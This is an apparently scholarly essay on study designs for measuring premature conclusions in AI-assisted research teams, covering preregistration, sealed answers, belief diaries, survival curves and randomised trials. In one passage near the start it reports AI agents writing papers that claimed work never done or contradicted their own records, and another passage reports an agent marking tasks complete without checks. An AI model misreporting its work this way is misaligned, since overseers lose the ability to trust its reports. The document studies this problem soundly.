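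Reviewers also have to check the plan. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 34.3% of surveyed reviewers for medical journals had examined a trial registry in the previous two years. It presents a tool that uses an AI model to compare a plan with a paper and shows the user the exact passages behind each judgement. For a study of teams, though, the finished paper is a poor record of the work. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine AI agents wrote papers on 15 open research problems. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. Organisers should therefore use instrument logs and raw data to count the tests each team ran, especially if an assistant writes the project summaries.

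Sometimes a team is right to break its plan. If an engineer finds a cracked sensor on the second day, and the arm moves accurately once she replaces it, another 60 runs would be a waste of time, but a crude count of broken plans would record a failure. Vaccaro's template for preregistration allows staged plans with decision rules, so the team could have written in advance that it would skip the remaining tests if replacing a part removed 90% of the error. If something unforeseen happens, the team can file a dated amendment before it changes course. Outside engineers can then judge whether the evidence at that point justified stopping, without knowing how the project ended or whether the team had an AI assistant.

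The baseline also depends on the quality of the plan. A team that plans only one test and runs it would not be flagged for stopping early, even if one test is too few. An assistant may also make plans longer or shorter. If it adds checks that nobody would run, teams with assistants will seem to stop early even if they investigate as thoroughly as the others. Organisers can prevent this by having every team register its plan before randomly assigning the assistants. That creates a smaller problem, because a plan for unassisted work may allow three weeks for reading maintenance logs that an assistant can read in an hour. The stopping rule should therefore specify tests and strength of evidence, not a number of days.

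Another remedy is to let an outsider decide what a conclusion must establish. Lee and colleagues asked ten scientists to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and to state the conditions that a successful one would have to meet. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions. Keeping AI out of the assessment was still hard. Claude Opus 5 drafted the task descriptions and marking criteria, to which the scientists made 112 edits, and GPT-6 Astra did the marking. GPT-6 Astra had also written some of the papers, and it passed the integrity check more often than any other agent, with 11 of its 15 papers.

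Early in a project, a team may have no hypothesis to register, but defenders of preregistration answer that the team can register when exploration ends. The robot engineers could explore freely for three weeks and then register a test of their favoured explanation on new data. Any conclusion they declared before running that test would count as early.

A team could still abuse this freedom by trying many analyses and registering only the one that worked. In Vaccaro's 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates toward it, language models showed strong anchoring, none at all or the reverse, depending on the version. Vaccaro wants researchers to disclose how many versions they tried. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stricter rule for research that uses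 language models to produce or label data. Researchers would register the analysis and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they can't have tuned the analysis to that model. Similarly, the robot team could run its final test on an arm it hasn't used before.

### Withholding an answer that already exists

Organisers can use a plan to tell whether a team stopped early by its own standard, but they need a known answer to tell whether the team's conclusion was wrong. If that answer is under embargo, they can compare each team's declared conclusion with the sealed findings on the day the project ends. If only the original researchers know the findings until then, the organisers can't give hints. The organisers could also ask the researchers to release one result in week five, and see which of the teams it contradicts reopen the question.

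The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues also used this design, but its hidden findings came from conference submissions rather than preregistered studies. The original researchers graded the agents' two papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the lower-scoring paper, the agent looked inside a model for signals that its data had changed. After a few signals failed, the agent concluded that none could work, which Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same question, called "a huge leap". Nguyen had already settled on an approach and knew that an AI had written the paper, so the grading was not blind. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report that the question was still open, which may have pushed them toward a negative conclusion. A study of human teams should let them record a question as unresolved.

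The choice of studies matters because a team could score well on some sets by always predicting that the hypothesis was supported. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports, so a team that always predicted support would score well on the ordinary papers but worse than a coin toss on the Registered Reports.

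Scheel and colleagues think the gap plausibly reflects less publication bias, fewer false positives or both. Researchers may also choose Registered Reports for ideas they doubt. Registering a plan alone doesn't seem to be enough. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that had no registered plan, and did not find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered group. The journal's promise to publish may matter more than the plan. Registered Reports are the better source of embargoed answers because journals will publish the disappointing ones too.

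Organisers also need to know how easily someone could guess the answer. On the Social Science Prediction Platform, researchers describe a study before anyone knows its results, and other people predict the findings. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which attracted 53,298 forecasts; 66 of the projects had results. The average forecast predicted the size of an effect quite well, though it was usually too high. Expertise in the field did not make forecasters more accurate, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

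If most forecasters predict the right answer before any research begins, a team that reaches it in week one may just have shared the common guess. Questions on which forecasts vary widely are therefore the most useful. Organisers shouldn't select the questions that forecasters got wrong, because early answers would then look bad whatever the teams did.

Findings that are already public would be easier to obtain, and 103 teams tried to reproduce some in the trial reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. But an assistant may have learned such findings in training. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave language models only the date of a past quarter and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2%. Six of seven modern models did better than a comparison model trained only on earlier text. Some models that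 couldn't have learned most of the outcomes also beat guessing, scoring up to 0.64 where guessing scores 0.5, apparently because their default answers happened to match the outcomes in certain periods.

Telling an assistant to forget what it knows doesn't work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this instruction with nine models on 470 forecasting questions, and Arunkumar and colleagues cite a 52% gap between models told to ignore their knowledge and models that lack it. Embargoing the findings is safer, because developers can't train a model on unreleased findings. But a conference talk may reveal the result, or a public registration may show what the researchers hoped to find, and an assistant with web access could come across either during the study.

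Before the project starts, organisers can search for such traces and ask the assistant for the answer many times without giving it any data. They should compare its success rate with an older model's rather than with chance. Lucky guesses will be rare on many questions. In *SciPredict* (2026), models correctly predicted only 14% to 26% of 405 recent experimental results in physics, biology and chemistry, and human experts predicted about 20%.

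The embargoed study may itself be wrong. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had an AI system rerun the code and data behind 4,452 articles from five leading economics journals. It flagged discrepancies with the published results in 3,460 of them (78%). A discrepancy in an appendix needn't change a paper's conclusion, but sensitivity to small amounts of data is harder to dismiss. In 963 of the 1,908 articles tested for this, removing a single unit of data changed at least one estimate by more than 100%.

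*Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its AI workflow reproduced 87% of 92 studies, and the failures were due to incomplete materials. It checked at most three analyses per paper, whereas Schwartz and colleagues counted discrepancies anywhere in an article or its appendix, so both results could be right. Neither result shows that a finding would hold up in a new experiment. Vaccaro cites a large psychology project in which 97% of the original studies had significant results but only 36% of the repeat studies did.

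Errors in the sealed answers distort some measures more than others. If the sealed answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are right 85% of the time, a perfectly calibrated team that is 95% confident in its answers will agree with them only about 82% of the time, and so will look overconfident. Comparisons between groups are less distorted. If teams without an assistant are right 80% of the time and teams with one 70%, they will agree with the sealed answers 71% and 64% of the time. The gap shrinks from ten points to seven, but the teams without an assistant still score higher.

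This works only if the teams' mistakes are unrelated to those in the sealed answers. An assistant trained on the literature that misled the original researchers may repeat their error, and its users would get credit for it. Organisers can reduce the risk by having someone repeat the embargoed study before they use it, but this takes time and makes a leak more likely.

### Planting the answer

Organisers who plant the answer know that it is right. They might fit a faulty sensor to the robot arm before the project starts, or generate two years of maintenance logs in which a worn gearbox causes the error. In 2010, for example, a few physicists secretly added a false signal to the data of the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors. Their colleagues knew that such tests might happen. They analysed the signal for about six months and prepared a paper before they learned, in March 2011, that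 it was fake.

With simulated data, organisers can also calculate how confident a team should be at each point. Suppose that either the controller or the sensor is at fault, that both are equally likely at the start, and that each simulated run points to the true cause 60% of the time. Each run that points to the controller multiplies the odds that it is at fault by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each run that points to the sensor divides them by 1.5. When the controller leads by five runs, the odds are about 7.6 to 1, which justifies 88% confidence. The lead must reach eight runs to justify 95%. A team that claims 95% confidence with a lead of five is therefore overconfident, even if the controller is at fault. Scored forecasts would reveal this overconfidence only on average, over many questions.

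Real evidence is rarely as tidy as evidence made for a test, and people who suspect a trick may keep testing longer than usual. An assistant might also notice that simulated noise is too regular and work out that the data are artificial. A fault planted in a real machine is harder to recognise as artificial. Organisers can also tell every team, with or without an assistant, that some projects contain a planted fault and others don't, so that suspicion affects both groups alike. But they can plant only faults they can imagine, so they can't use this design to measure how often teams overlook a cause that nobody has thought of.

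## The case for following the inquiry as it unfolds

A team can name the planted fault and still have investigated badly. If an assistant's first suggestion is right 70% of the time, about 14 of 20 teams that accept it without running any tests will be right. Researchers who only compare answers with the truth can't distinguish those 14 from teams that ran every test they should have. The careful teams have an advantage only when the assistant is wrong, because they might notice the error.

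Researchers in human-computer interaction (how people work with machines) and team cognition (how groups share and combine what they know) want to record the inquiry itself. Process measures describe how a team investigates, not whether its answer is right. Organisers can collect them every week, while the truth about an open question may take years to emerge.

Process measures can also distinguish mistakes that look the same in the final answer. *EJAI* (2026), which tested tools to help residents judge the effects of data centres, describes two forms of premature closure. People using a dashboard inferred possible effects from county statistics without causal evidence, while those using a single AI assistant accepted its answer without checking how it had been constructed. Better data might help the dashboard users, but the assistant users need a reason to check the answer they are given.

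### Five measures and how to collect them

| Measure | What counts | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses still open | Explanations to which a team member gives at least a 5% chance that week | Belief diaries |
| Searches for contrary evidence | Tests, reading or questions that could count against the leading explanation | Observers, chat logs, lab notebooks |
| Share of assistant output checked | Of the assistant's results that the team used, the share that someone tested or compared with another source | Version histories, chat logs, diaries |
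| Time to declared conclusion | Weeks from the start of the project to the declared conclusion | Project log, diaries |
| Reopening rate | Share of declared conclusions that the team returns to within a fixed period | Project log, version histories |

A belief diary is a short form that each team member fills in privately every week. Members list the explanations they still consider possible, give each a probability, reserve some probability for "something else", and note what changed their minds. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) used daily diaries for eight days in a field experiment, because people who report soon after an event have less time to misremember it. The researchers reviewed the entries every day and took precautions against AI-written ones.

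Organisers can borrow some of the questions from existing work. In *Kolab* (2026), a benchmark for people working with AI agents on long tasks, participants estimate the chance that their final output still contains a material error. Cummings-Koether (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, compared how often people believed their answers were correct, how often they believed they could prove it, and how often the answers were correct. A robot engineer who is 95% sure of the cause but doubts she could prove it to a colleague gives the organisers a useful warning, though both answers are self-reports.

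A simple count of open hypotheses can mislead. An engineer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the controller caused a fault, 30% that the sensors did and 20% that the gearbox did has three open hypotheses, but so does one who puts the chances at 90%, 5% and 5%. A better measure is the effective number of hypotheses, 1/Σp², where p is the probability of each explanation. It is 2.6 for the first engineer and 1.2 for the second. If an assistant lists ten more causes, the number won't rise unless someone thinks they are reasonably likely. The number should fall as evidence comes in, but a steep fall in a week when the team learned nothing new may mean the team is reaching a conclusion too early.

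Deciding what counts as a search for contrary evidence requires more judgement. Running the arm with an empty gripper counts, but another run at full load doesn't if the team expects the same result whatever the cause. *Beyond Information Retrieval* (2026), a six-week study of 201 schoolchildren solving problems in groups, divided 300 minutes of video into units of 15 to 20 seconds and had two people classify each one independently. Forty research teams working full time for eight weeks would produce about 12,800 hours of video, so observers could watch only a sample.

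Automatic records are easier to collect but harder to interpret. In the browsing data behind *The New Shape of Search* (2026), a web search followed 19.1% of sessions with an AI assistant within half an hour, and 26.8% within an hour. But a person's next action online may have nothing to do with the session. An engineer who searches for "controller delay" after a session could be looking for evidence for a conclusion, looking for evidence against it, or ordering a part.

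To calculate the share of output checked, organisers have to decide which outputs to include. Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues (2026), in *Less Deliberate in Teams*, surveyed 96 students after each of six assignments. "Did not verify" made up 7.4% of responses for individual assignments and 32.6% for team assignments. People may check less in teams, but students with nothing to check may account for much of the difference, because the share who said they hadn't used an AI model rose almost as much, from 12.9% to 33.7%. One of the team assignments also involved no coding. The measure should therefore cover only output that the team went on to use.

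Checks also vary in strength. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) counted 98 reports of reading the generated code and 82 of looking at a plot, but only 14 of running a suite of tests and 10 of asking a colleague. Another 14 involved asking the AI to explain its own code. Organisers should record the kind of check, because otherwise looking at a plot will count as much as a test on the real arm.

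Version histories help because they show whether a test came before or after the latest change. If the robot team tests its controller at noon and the assistant rewrites it at two, the team hasn't tested the version it is using. *Soei* (2026) examined 893 episodes of an AI agent editing code in everyday use. About one in four ended without an independent check after the last edit. Of the to-do items that the agent marked complete after an edit, 57.8% had no check in between.

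Dating a conclusion can also be difficult, because teams may stop investigating without announcing it. Every member should record in the diary each week whether they think the question is still open. If the project log has no entry for the conclusion, organisers can date it to the first week in which most members say the question is no longer open.

### Time-to-conclusion curves

Organisers can't average the times teams take to reach a conclusion, because some teams will still be working when the study ends. Those teams' times are censored, which means the organisers know only that they are longer than the study. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who outlive a trial, and their solution works here too. For each week, the organisers divide the number of teams that reach a conclusion by the number whose question was still open when the week began.

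Consider a hypothetical study with 20 teams in each group.

| Week | Group | Open at start | Conclude | Weekly rate | Share of all 20 still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assisted | 20 | 8 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | Control | 20 | 2 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | Assisted | 12 | 6 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | Control | 18 | 4 | 22% | 70% |

If h₁ is the rate in week one, h₂ the rate in week two and so on, the share still open after t weeks is

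S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ).

For the assisted teams, that is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Plotted week by week, these shares form a Kaplan–Meier curve, which starts at 100% and drops whenever a team concludes. The assisted curve falls below half in week two, while the control curve is still at 70%. Averaging only the teams that had finished would give 1.4 weeks for the assisted teams and 1.7 for the controls. This would hide most of the gap because it leaves out the 14 control teams that were still working.

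If the assistant had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear less than 1% of the time by the standard test for such curves. A regression can summarise the effect in one number. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses one to study when AI agents first make a claim. It fits a separate baseline for each step and censors agents that never make a claim at step 20. In the example here, an assisted team's odds of concluding are six times a control team's in week one (8 to 12, against 2 to 18) and 3.5 times in week two. The regression's combined estimate is about 4.5 times.

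Teams may also leave the study early. If a team withdraws because its robot is needed elsewhere, the organisers can count it for the weeks it took part and drop it from the later ones. *The Stagnant Persistence Paradox* (2025), which applies the method to students leaving university, states the assumption that, given what the researchers have observed, the reason they lose track of someone is unrelated to that person's chance of having the event. A team that withdraws because it is stuck breaks this assumption, and dropping it makes the group look faster than it was.

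The organisers should report the share of teams that concluded, the share that gave up and the share still working. Treating teams that gave up as censored can overstate how many reached an answer. If five of ten teams abandon the question in week one and the other five declare a conclusion in week two, censoring the first five makes the rate in week two five out of five. The curve then drops to zero as if all ten teams had reached an answer, although only five did.

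### Why faster need not mean premature

The curves for the 40 teams show that teams with an assistant reach conclusions sooner. They would look the same whether the assistant had found good evidence in the maintenance logs or had persuaded the teams to accept a guess. To distinguish these cases, the organisers need to know what happened to the conclusions afterwards. The next table follows the conclusions reached in the first two weeks through to week eight, and shows two possible outcomes for the assisted teams.

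| Fate of the conclusion by week eight | Assisted, if sound | Assisted, if hasty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, never reopened | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Right, reopened and confirmed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, reopened | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong, never reopened | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 14 | 6 |

The reopening rates are similar, at 14% for the sound teams, 21% for the hasty ones and 17% for the controls. A low rate can mean that the conclusions were good or that nobody rechecked them. Accuracy distinguishes these two explanations, since the sound teams were right 93% of the time and the hasty ones 57%. The four wrong conclusions that nobody reopened are the most telling result.

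Even 57% accuracy doesn't show that the teams concluded too early. If they had said they were 60% sure, and more tests weren't worth running, stopping was reasonable. If they had said 90%, about 13 of their 14 conclusions should have been right, but only eight were. The organisers therefore need each team's confidence on the day it concluded, which they can take from the diaries.

Two comparisons in the table are unfair. First, a team that concludes in week one has seven weeks to reopen the question, while a team that concludes in week seven has one. Organisers can correct for this by counting reopenings within, say, four weeks of each conclusion, and treating teams with less follow-up as censored. Second, the six control teams that finished early may have had the easiest faults. Random assignment made the two groups of 20 similar, but it doesn't make the 14 early finishers in one group comparable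 to the six in the other. It would be fairer to ask all 40 teams for their best answer and confidence in week eight, and count how many in each group were confident in a wrong answer.

### The Microsoft research sprint

Researchers have only begun to collect records like these from working research teams. *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes a pilot at Microsoft in which twelve applied AI researchers, in three teams of four, had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper. The topic was how to capture the way a research idea develops and find the gaps in it when people and AI agents work together. The teams could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot as they liked, but had fixed cutoffs for choosing an idea, designing the study, running it, analysing the results and writing.

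A silent observer sat with each team and recorded every visible AI interaction, noting whether the team accepted, modified or rejected the output or left it unresolved. Participants answered short surveys between stages and faced critical questions at the end. The observers logged 33 interactions. Teams accepted one output, modified five and rejected none. The observers recorded no decision for the other 27.

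Sankaran and Banerjee point out that for those 27 blanks, someone may have made the decision privately or later, or the observer may have been too busy to write it down. The blanks therefore don't show that 27 outputs went unchecked. If modifying an output counts as evaluating it, the teams could have evaluated anywhere from 15% (five of 33) to 100% of the outputs.

The participants' own accounts are more informative. Two of the three teams said they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting", and the third complained that it had no time to take in the AI's results and make informed decisions. After about half an hour, one team decided to design its experiment without AI. In another, teammates struggled to follow Claude's summary of hypotheses because it had so many unexplained acronyms. Participants also described working in separate private sessions, which left one person to combine the results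 by their own judgement.

All three teams had AI and were short of time, so the pilot cannot separate the effects of the two. People who have to write a paper in 100 minutes would probably skip checks even without AI. To find out what the assistant adds, organisers would also need rushed teams without one, and unhurried teams with and without one. Sankaran and Banerjee acknowledge this, and also name unclear roles and unpractised workflows as possible causes. They say their case for new tools would be weaker if practice or better facilitation alone solved the problems.

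Nobody scored the quality of the teams' papers or of the complete draft that an autonomous AI system produced during the same session. The pilot also ended before any team could have reopened a conclusion. Its main lesson is about method, because trained observers sitting beside four people lost track of 82% of the decisions they were meant to record.

### A scientific team from March to June

*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) followed a small scientific team whose members worked in different places on large biological datasets. Between March and June 2026, the researchers held two group and four individual interviews, observed five working sessions and read selected Copilot chats. Four team members took part. The team kept its notes, definitions and earlier work in a shared repository that both people and AI agents could use.

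Before an analysis, the agent would ask the team about its aims and methods, one question at a time. Once, three people gave three different answers to the same question. Averaging the diaries too soon can misrepresent such disagreement. If three engineers are each certain of a different cause, the average gives each cause a probability of one third, and the team seems to be keeping three possibilities open when no member is. Organisers should first calculate the effective number of open hypotheses for each person and report disagreement separately.

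The sessions also show how much a chat log can miss. While the team worked around one screen, people disagreed, reframed the problem and made side decisions that often didn't reach the prompt or the written specification. When members handed over code written by an agent, colleagues could see what the code did but often not why. Lindley and colleagues found a similar gap in a machine-learning team of seven. Its members rarely recorded the alternatives they had rejected in meetings, and a study of premature conclusions needs that information.

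The study by Lindley and colleagues provides evidence about how teams lose track of their reasoning, and it lasted long enough for the researchers to see habits change. *Out of sync* (2026), which followed 17 student teams for five weeks, is another of the few studies that last longer than a session. But Lindley and colleagues had no comparison team, and they didn't count conclusions or test whether any were right. The agent's questions may also have made the scientists more careful.

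### Follow-up requests in OpenAI's logs

OpenAI's logs cover far more people in much less detail. The 1,819 scientists in them followed up on about a third of their requests. Liao and colleagues found that, for the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. The scientists may have checked most carefully where mistakes matter most, or the assistant may have given worse first answers to harder requests.

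Asking for a shorter abstract and asking whether a mechanism makes sense both count as follow-ups. According to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), the follow-up rate was highest for writing and communication, at 38%, compared with 34% for both research software and analysing evidence and theory. Many of the follow-ups on writing were presumably about style. In the same report, 45.4% of surveyed users named the time spent checking and correcting output as a difficulty, more than named any other. Some of that checking must happen outside the chat, where OpenAI has no record of it.

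To protect the scientists' privacy, software classified the messages and the researchers saw only the categories. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) relays criticisms from *Nature*'s coverage that nobody could check the classification by hand and that the participants were all interested in using AI. Liao told *Nature* that nobody yet knows how many of the AI's ideas end up in finished papers. An organiser with the same logs could count how often a team questioned its assistant, but would still need diaries and project records to learn whether the answers changed what the team believed.

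### Observation, private chats and silent thinking

Like weekly forecasts, diaries and observers may make teams more careful than usual. A question such as "Did you check what the assistant told you?" can also bias the comparison between groups, because it reminds only the assisted teams to check. Organisers can instead ask everyone whether they checked results they hadn't produced themselves, such as a colleague's spreadsheet or an assistant's code. As with forecasts, they can measure the effect of diaries by leaving some teams in each group without diaries and comparing the version histories.

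Private chats are harder to record. An engineer may use a personal account for questions she would rather not ask in front of colleagues, and those are often the ones that reveal doubt. Organisers can provide a project account and ask each week roughly how much AI use took place elsewhere, but their records will still have gaps. Even complete chat logs would miss many checks. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) watched ten scientists who study cells in tissue as they used an AI agent on their own data. Four of them inspected data or results in napari, a separate image viewer. One asked the agent to check the cell boundaries it had drawn, received static plots and said they weren't what was needed. Three minutes later the scientist was looking at the cells in napari, which an organiser with only the chat log would not see.

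More checking is not always better, either. Participants in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) treated AI output as wrong until they had checked it, and one stopped using AI to find research papers because weeding out false references would take as long as finding the papers without it. Under the stopping rule, a check is worth making only while its benefit outweighs the time and effort it takes. That benefit shrinks as the assistant makes fewer mistakes, so a team that checks less as its assistant improves may be behaving sensibly.

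It also matters which outputs a team checks. One robot team might check 18 of the assistant's 20 outputs but skip the noise model and the comparison of controllers, the two its whole conclusion depends on. Another might check only those two. Scored by the share of outputs checked, the first team would get 90% and the second 10%, although the second investigated better. Organisers can avoid this by asking an outside engineer to list the results that a conclusion depends on and counting how many the team checked.

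Much of an inquiry leaves no record. An engineer might rule out the gearbox as the cause of a fault while walking to lunch and never mention it. Software can capture some hesitation. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), the keystroke record includes a message that a participant typed into the chat box and deleted, unsent, about five minutes later. But the record doesn't show why the participant deleted it. A diary may give the reason, or a tidier version the writer made up afterwards.

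These missing thoughts could also bias the comparison between the groups. Someone with an assistant may type "Could it be the gearbox?" into a chat, where the organisers can count it, while someone without one may ask a colleague in the corridor. Counting alternatives in chat logs would make the assisted teams look more thorough just because they typed more. To compare the groups, organisers should rely on records that both produce in the same way, such as the diaries and the robot arm's logs, and use the chats to work out why the groups differ.

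## The case for randomising access to assistants

Good records may show that teams with an assistant settle on an answer sooner than teams without one, but they can't show that the assistant is the reason. People who choose to use assistants differ from people who don't, in ways that could also affect how quickly they settle. Experimenters therefore want to assign assistants at random. They call such a trial an uplift study, an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes human performance.

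### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

*Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists that the AI company Anthropic ran early in 2026. Of those surveyed, 20% regularly used a coding agent, an assistant that writes and runs analysis code by itself. The share was 39% among economists and 6% in public health. Researchers with typically male names were about twice as likely to use one as those with typically female names. Users had posted about 75% more working papers than others in the same discipline and career stage. The agents may have caused some of that difference, but ambitious researchers probably post more papers anyway and try new tools earlier.

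The gap between users and non-users has two parts:

observed gap = effect of the assistant on its users + gap that would exist if nobody had one.

Suppose an assistant has no effect on when researchers reach conclusions. Half of all researchers are impatient and conclude too early 30% of the time, while the patient half do so 10% of the time. If 80% of the impatient researchers and 20% of the patient ones use the assistant, users will conclude too early 26% of the time and non-users 14%. The assistant would appear to nearly double the rate of early conclusions. If patient researchers were more likely to use it, it would appear to reduce that rate. Random assignment makes the part of the gap caused by who chooses the assistant zero on average, because impatient and patient researchers are equally likely to be given it.

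Anthropic's later trial of its own coding agent, Claude Code, allows both comparisons. As Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes, the researchers gave 400 social scientists access at random, and also followed about 250 who had already chosen to use coding agents. The Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다*, gives the results for both groups relative to the same control group:

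| Outcome over six months | Already used coding agents | Randomly given Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | +24% | +14% |
| Papers submitted or posted | +27% | +3.5% |
| Quality of papers, in standard deviations | +0.28 | +0.02 |

Some of the difference between the columns may be a real effect of the agents, since the early users had more practice and many of the people given Claude Code didn't use it regularly. But someone who saw only the early users' results could easily have credited the agents with a large rise in the number and quality of papers. The same mistake is possible when measuring premature conclusions, and nobody can know in advance whether it would overstate or understate the effect of the assistants.

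### Assigning people, teams or questions

Organisers can randomly assign people, teams or questions. Assigning people gives a study the most units for a given budget. It works well when participants work alone, but badly within a team, because team members reach their conclusions together. If one robot engineer has an assistant and a teammate doesn't, the teammate will still hear what the assistant suggested, and both will have agreed to the same entry in the project log. Statisticians call it interference when one group's treatment reaches the other. Interference usually makes the groups look more alike, so organisers may miss a real effect.

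One remedy for interference is to randomise larger units. Anthropic assigned whole departments in its trial, so colleagues who share an office or a project were less likely to end up in different groups. But researchers also work with people at other universities, and assigning departments doesn't prevent interference between those co-authors.

The team is the natural unit to randomise in a study of premature conclusions, because the team declares the conclusion. The main danger is that some teams will withdraw after the draw. If the most impatient control teams leave because they had hoped for an assistant, the remaining control teams will be unusually patient, and the assistant will appear to cause haste. Organisers should therefore form the teams before they draw lots, and keep collecting answers from teams that withdraw. They could also promise every control team an assistant after the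 study, which would reduce disappointment, but teams that expect an assistant may put off their hardest work until they get it.

If each team has several questions to work on, organisers can randomise which questions it uses an assistant for, rather than which teams get one. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, did this with individual tasks in its trials with software developers. The robot team might use an assistant to investigate a fault in the arm but not a fault in the battery. Because the same people work on both faults, differences in patience or skill between teams matter much less. The questions still differ in difficulty, so the study needs many of them.

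Assigning questions can introduce a bias of its own because a team's hours are limited. If the assistant helps the team finish with the arm in two days, it may spend the rest of the fortnight on the battery, investigating it more carefully than it would have if it had never used an assistant. The work on the arm then looks hasty by comparison. Habits can also carry over between questions. An engineer who has just caught the assistant in a mistake about the arm may be more suspicious of the first explanation for the battery. Organisers can limit the first problem by giving each question its own weeks, which makes the design a crossover.

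### Letting each team work both ways

In a crossover trial, every team works for one period with the assistant and one without it, in random order. Medical researchers use this design for drugs that relieve chronic conditions, because it lets them compare each patient with themselves. They leave a gap between the periods so that the first drug can wear off.

What people learn from an assistant may not wear off. Suppose an assistant raises a team's chance of concluding too early from 20% to 40%, and half of the added haste persists as a habit after the assistant has gone. Teams that start with the assistant conclude too early 40% of the time and then 30%, a difference of 10 points. Teams that start without it go from 20% to 40%, a difference of 20 points. The trial averages the two and puts the effect at 15 points, when it is really 20. In general, if the true effect is τ and the part that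 carries over is λ, the estimate is

τ − λ/2.

The trial can also overestimate the effect. If a bad experience with the assistant makes teams warier than they were at the start, and they conclude too early only 10% of the time in their second period, the trial will estimate the effect at 25 points.

Crossover designs have two further problems when used to study premature conclusions. A team can't investigate the same question twice, so each period needs a new one, and organisers have to balance the difficulty of the questions across both conditions. Reopening rates also become harder to interpret. If a team reaches a conclusion with the assistant in week three and contrary evidence arrives in week six, after the assistant has been withdrawn, the team has to decide whether to reopen the question without it. A low reopening rate might then reflect the missing assistant.

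A crossover suits short questions whose answers organisers can check within each period. For an inquiry that lasts two months and may need reopening in the third, keeping each team in one condition throughout is safer. If organisers run a crossover and suspect that habits have carried over, they can still compare the teams in the first period alone, which is an ordinary randomised trial with less data.

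### Two trials that lasted for weeks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that kept its groups apart for eight weeks. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial with support from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body founded by AI companies), Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation.

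The main outcome was completion of a core set of laboratory tasks, which assessors judged without knowing who had used AI. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the set. With so few successes, the results are compatible with a completion rate with AI anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. The study also tested models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since surpassed.

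Organisers of longer studies can learn from how the trial handled its control group and dropouts. Participants went online only during sessions, on laptops supplied by the trial's organisers, who blocked AI models for the control group. In exit surveys, only 4 of the 76 controls reported using AI to help with the study. Hong and colleagues also counted the 25 people who quit or missed too many sessions as not having completed the tasks, so dropouts couldn't make either group look better.

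Completion rates provide little evidence about premature conclusions, because the goals were fixed, someone already knew what success looked like, and participants could try each task as often as they liked. The changes in participants' beliefs about AI are more relevant. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it came to think it would have helped them more. Trust in an assistant can evidently change over weeks of work, though a person can come to trust an assistant less and still be too sure of their own results.

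The organisers could have tested for overconfidence by also asking participants, before the assessors judged each attempt, for the probability that it would pass. If both groups passed 40% of the time, but people with AI had expected to pass 70% of the time and the controls 50%, AI would have increased overconfidence without changing the success rate. The organisers could also have seen whether repeated failures over 39 sessions corrected the overconfidence.

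The trial of Claude Code lasted longer, but its organisers had much less control. It began in March 2026 with 1,208 quantitative social scientists at universities in the United States and Canada. The organisers set aside the 248 who already used coding agents, gave 400 of the other 960 a tutorial and two months of free access, and kept the remaining 560 as a control group. They registered their outcomes and analyses in advance, and surveyed everyone at the start, after three months and after six. About 80% of each group answered the last survey.

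Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers led the study. Massenkoff works for Anthropic, and Wilmers took a paid position there during the study while on leave from MIT. 송 reports that MIT's business school paid for the research, and that Anthropic supplied accounts and the computing for the analysis but no money. But in their recruitment notice, Lyttelton and Wilmers named the Gates Foundation and Anthropic as funders.

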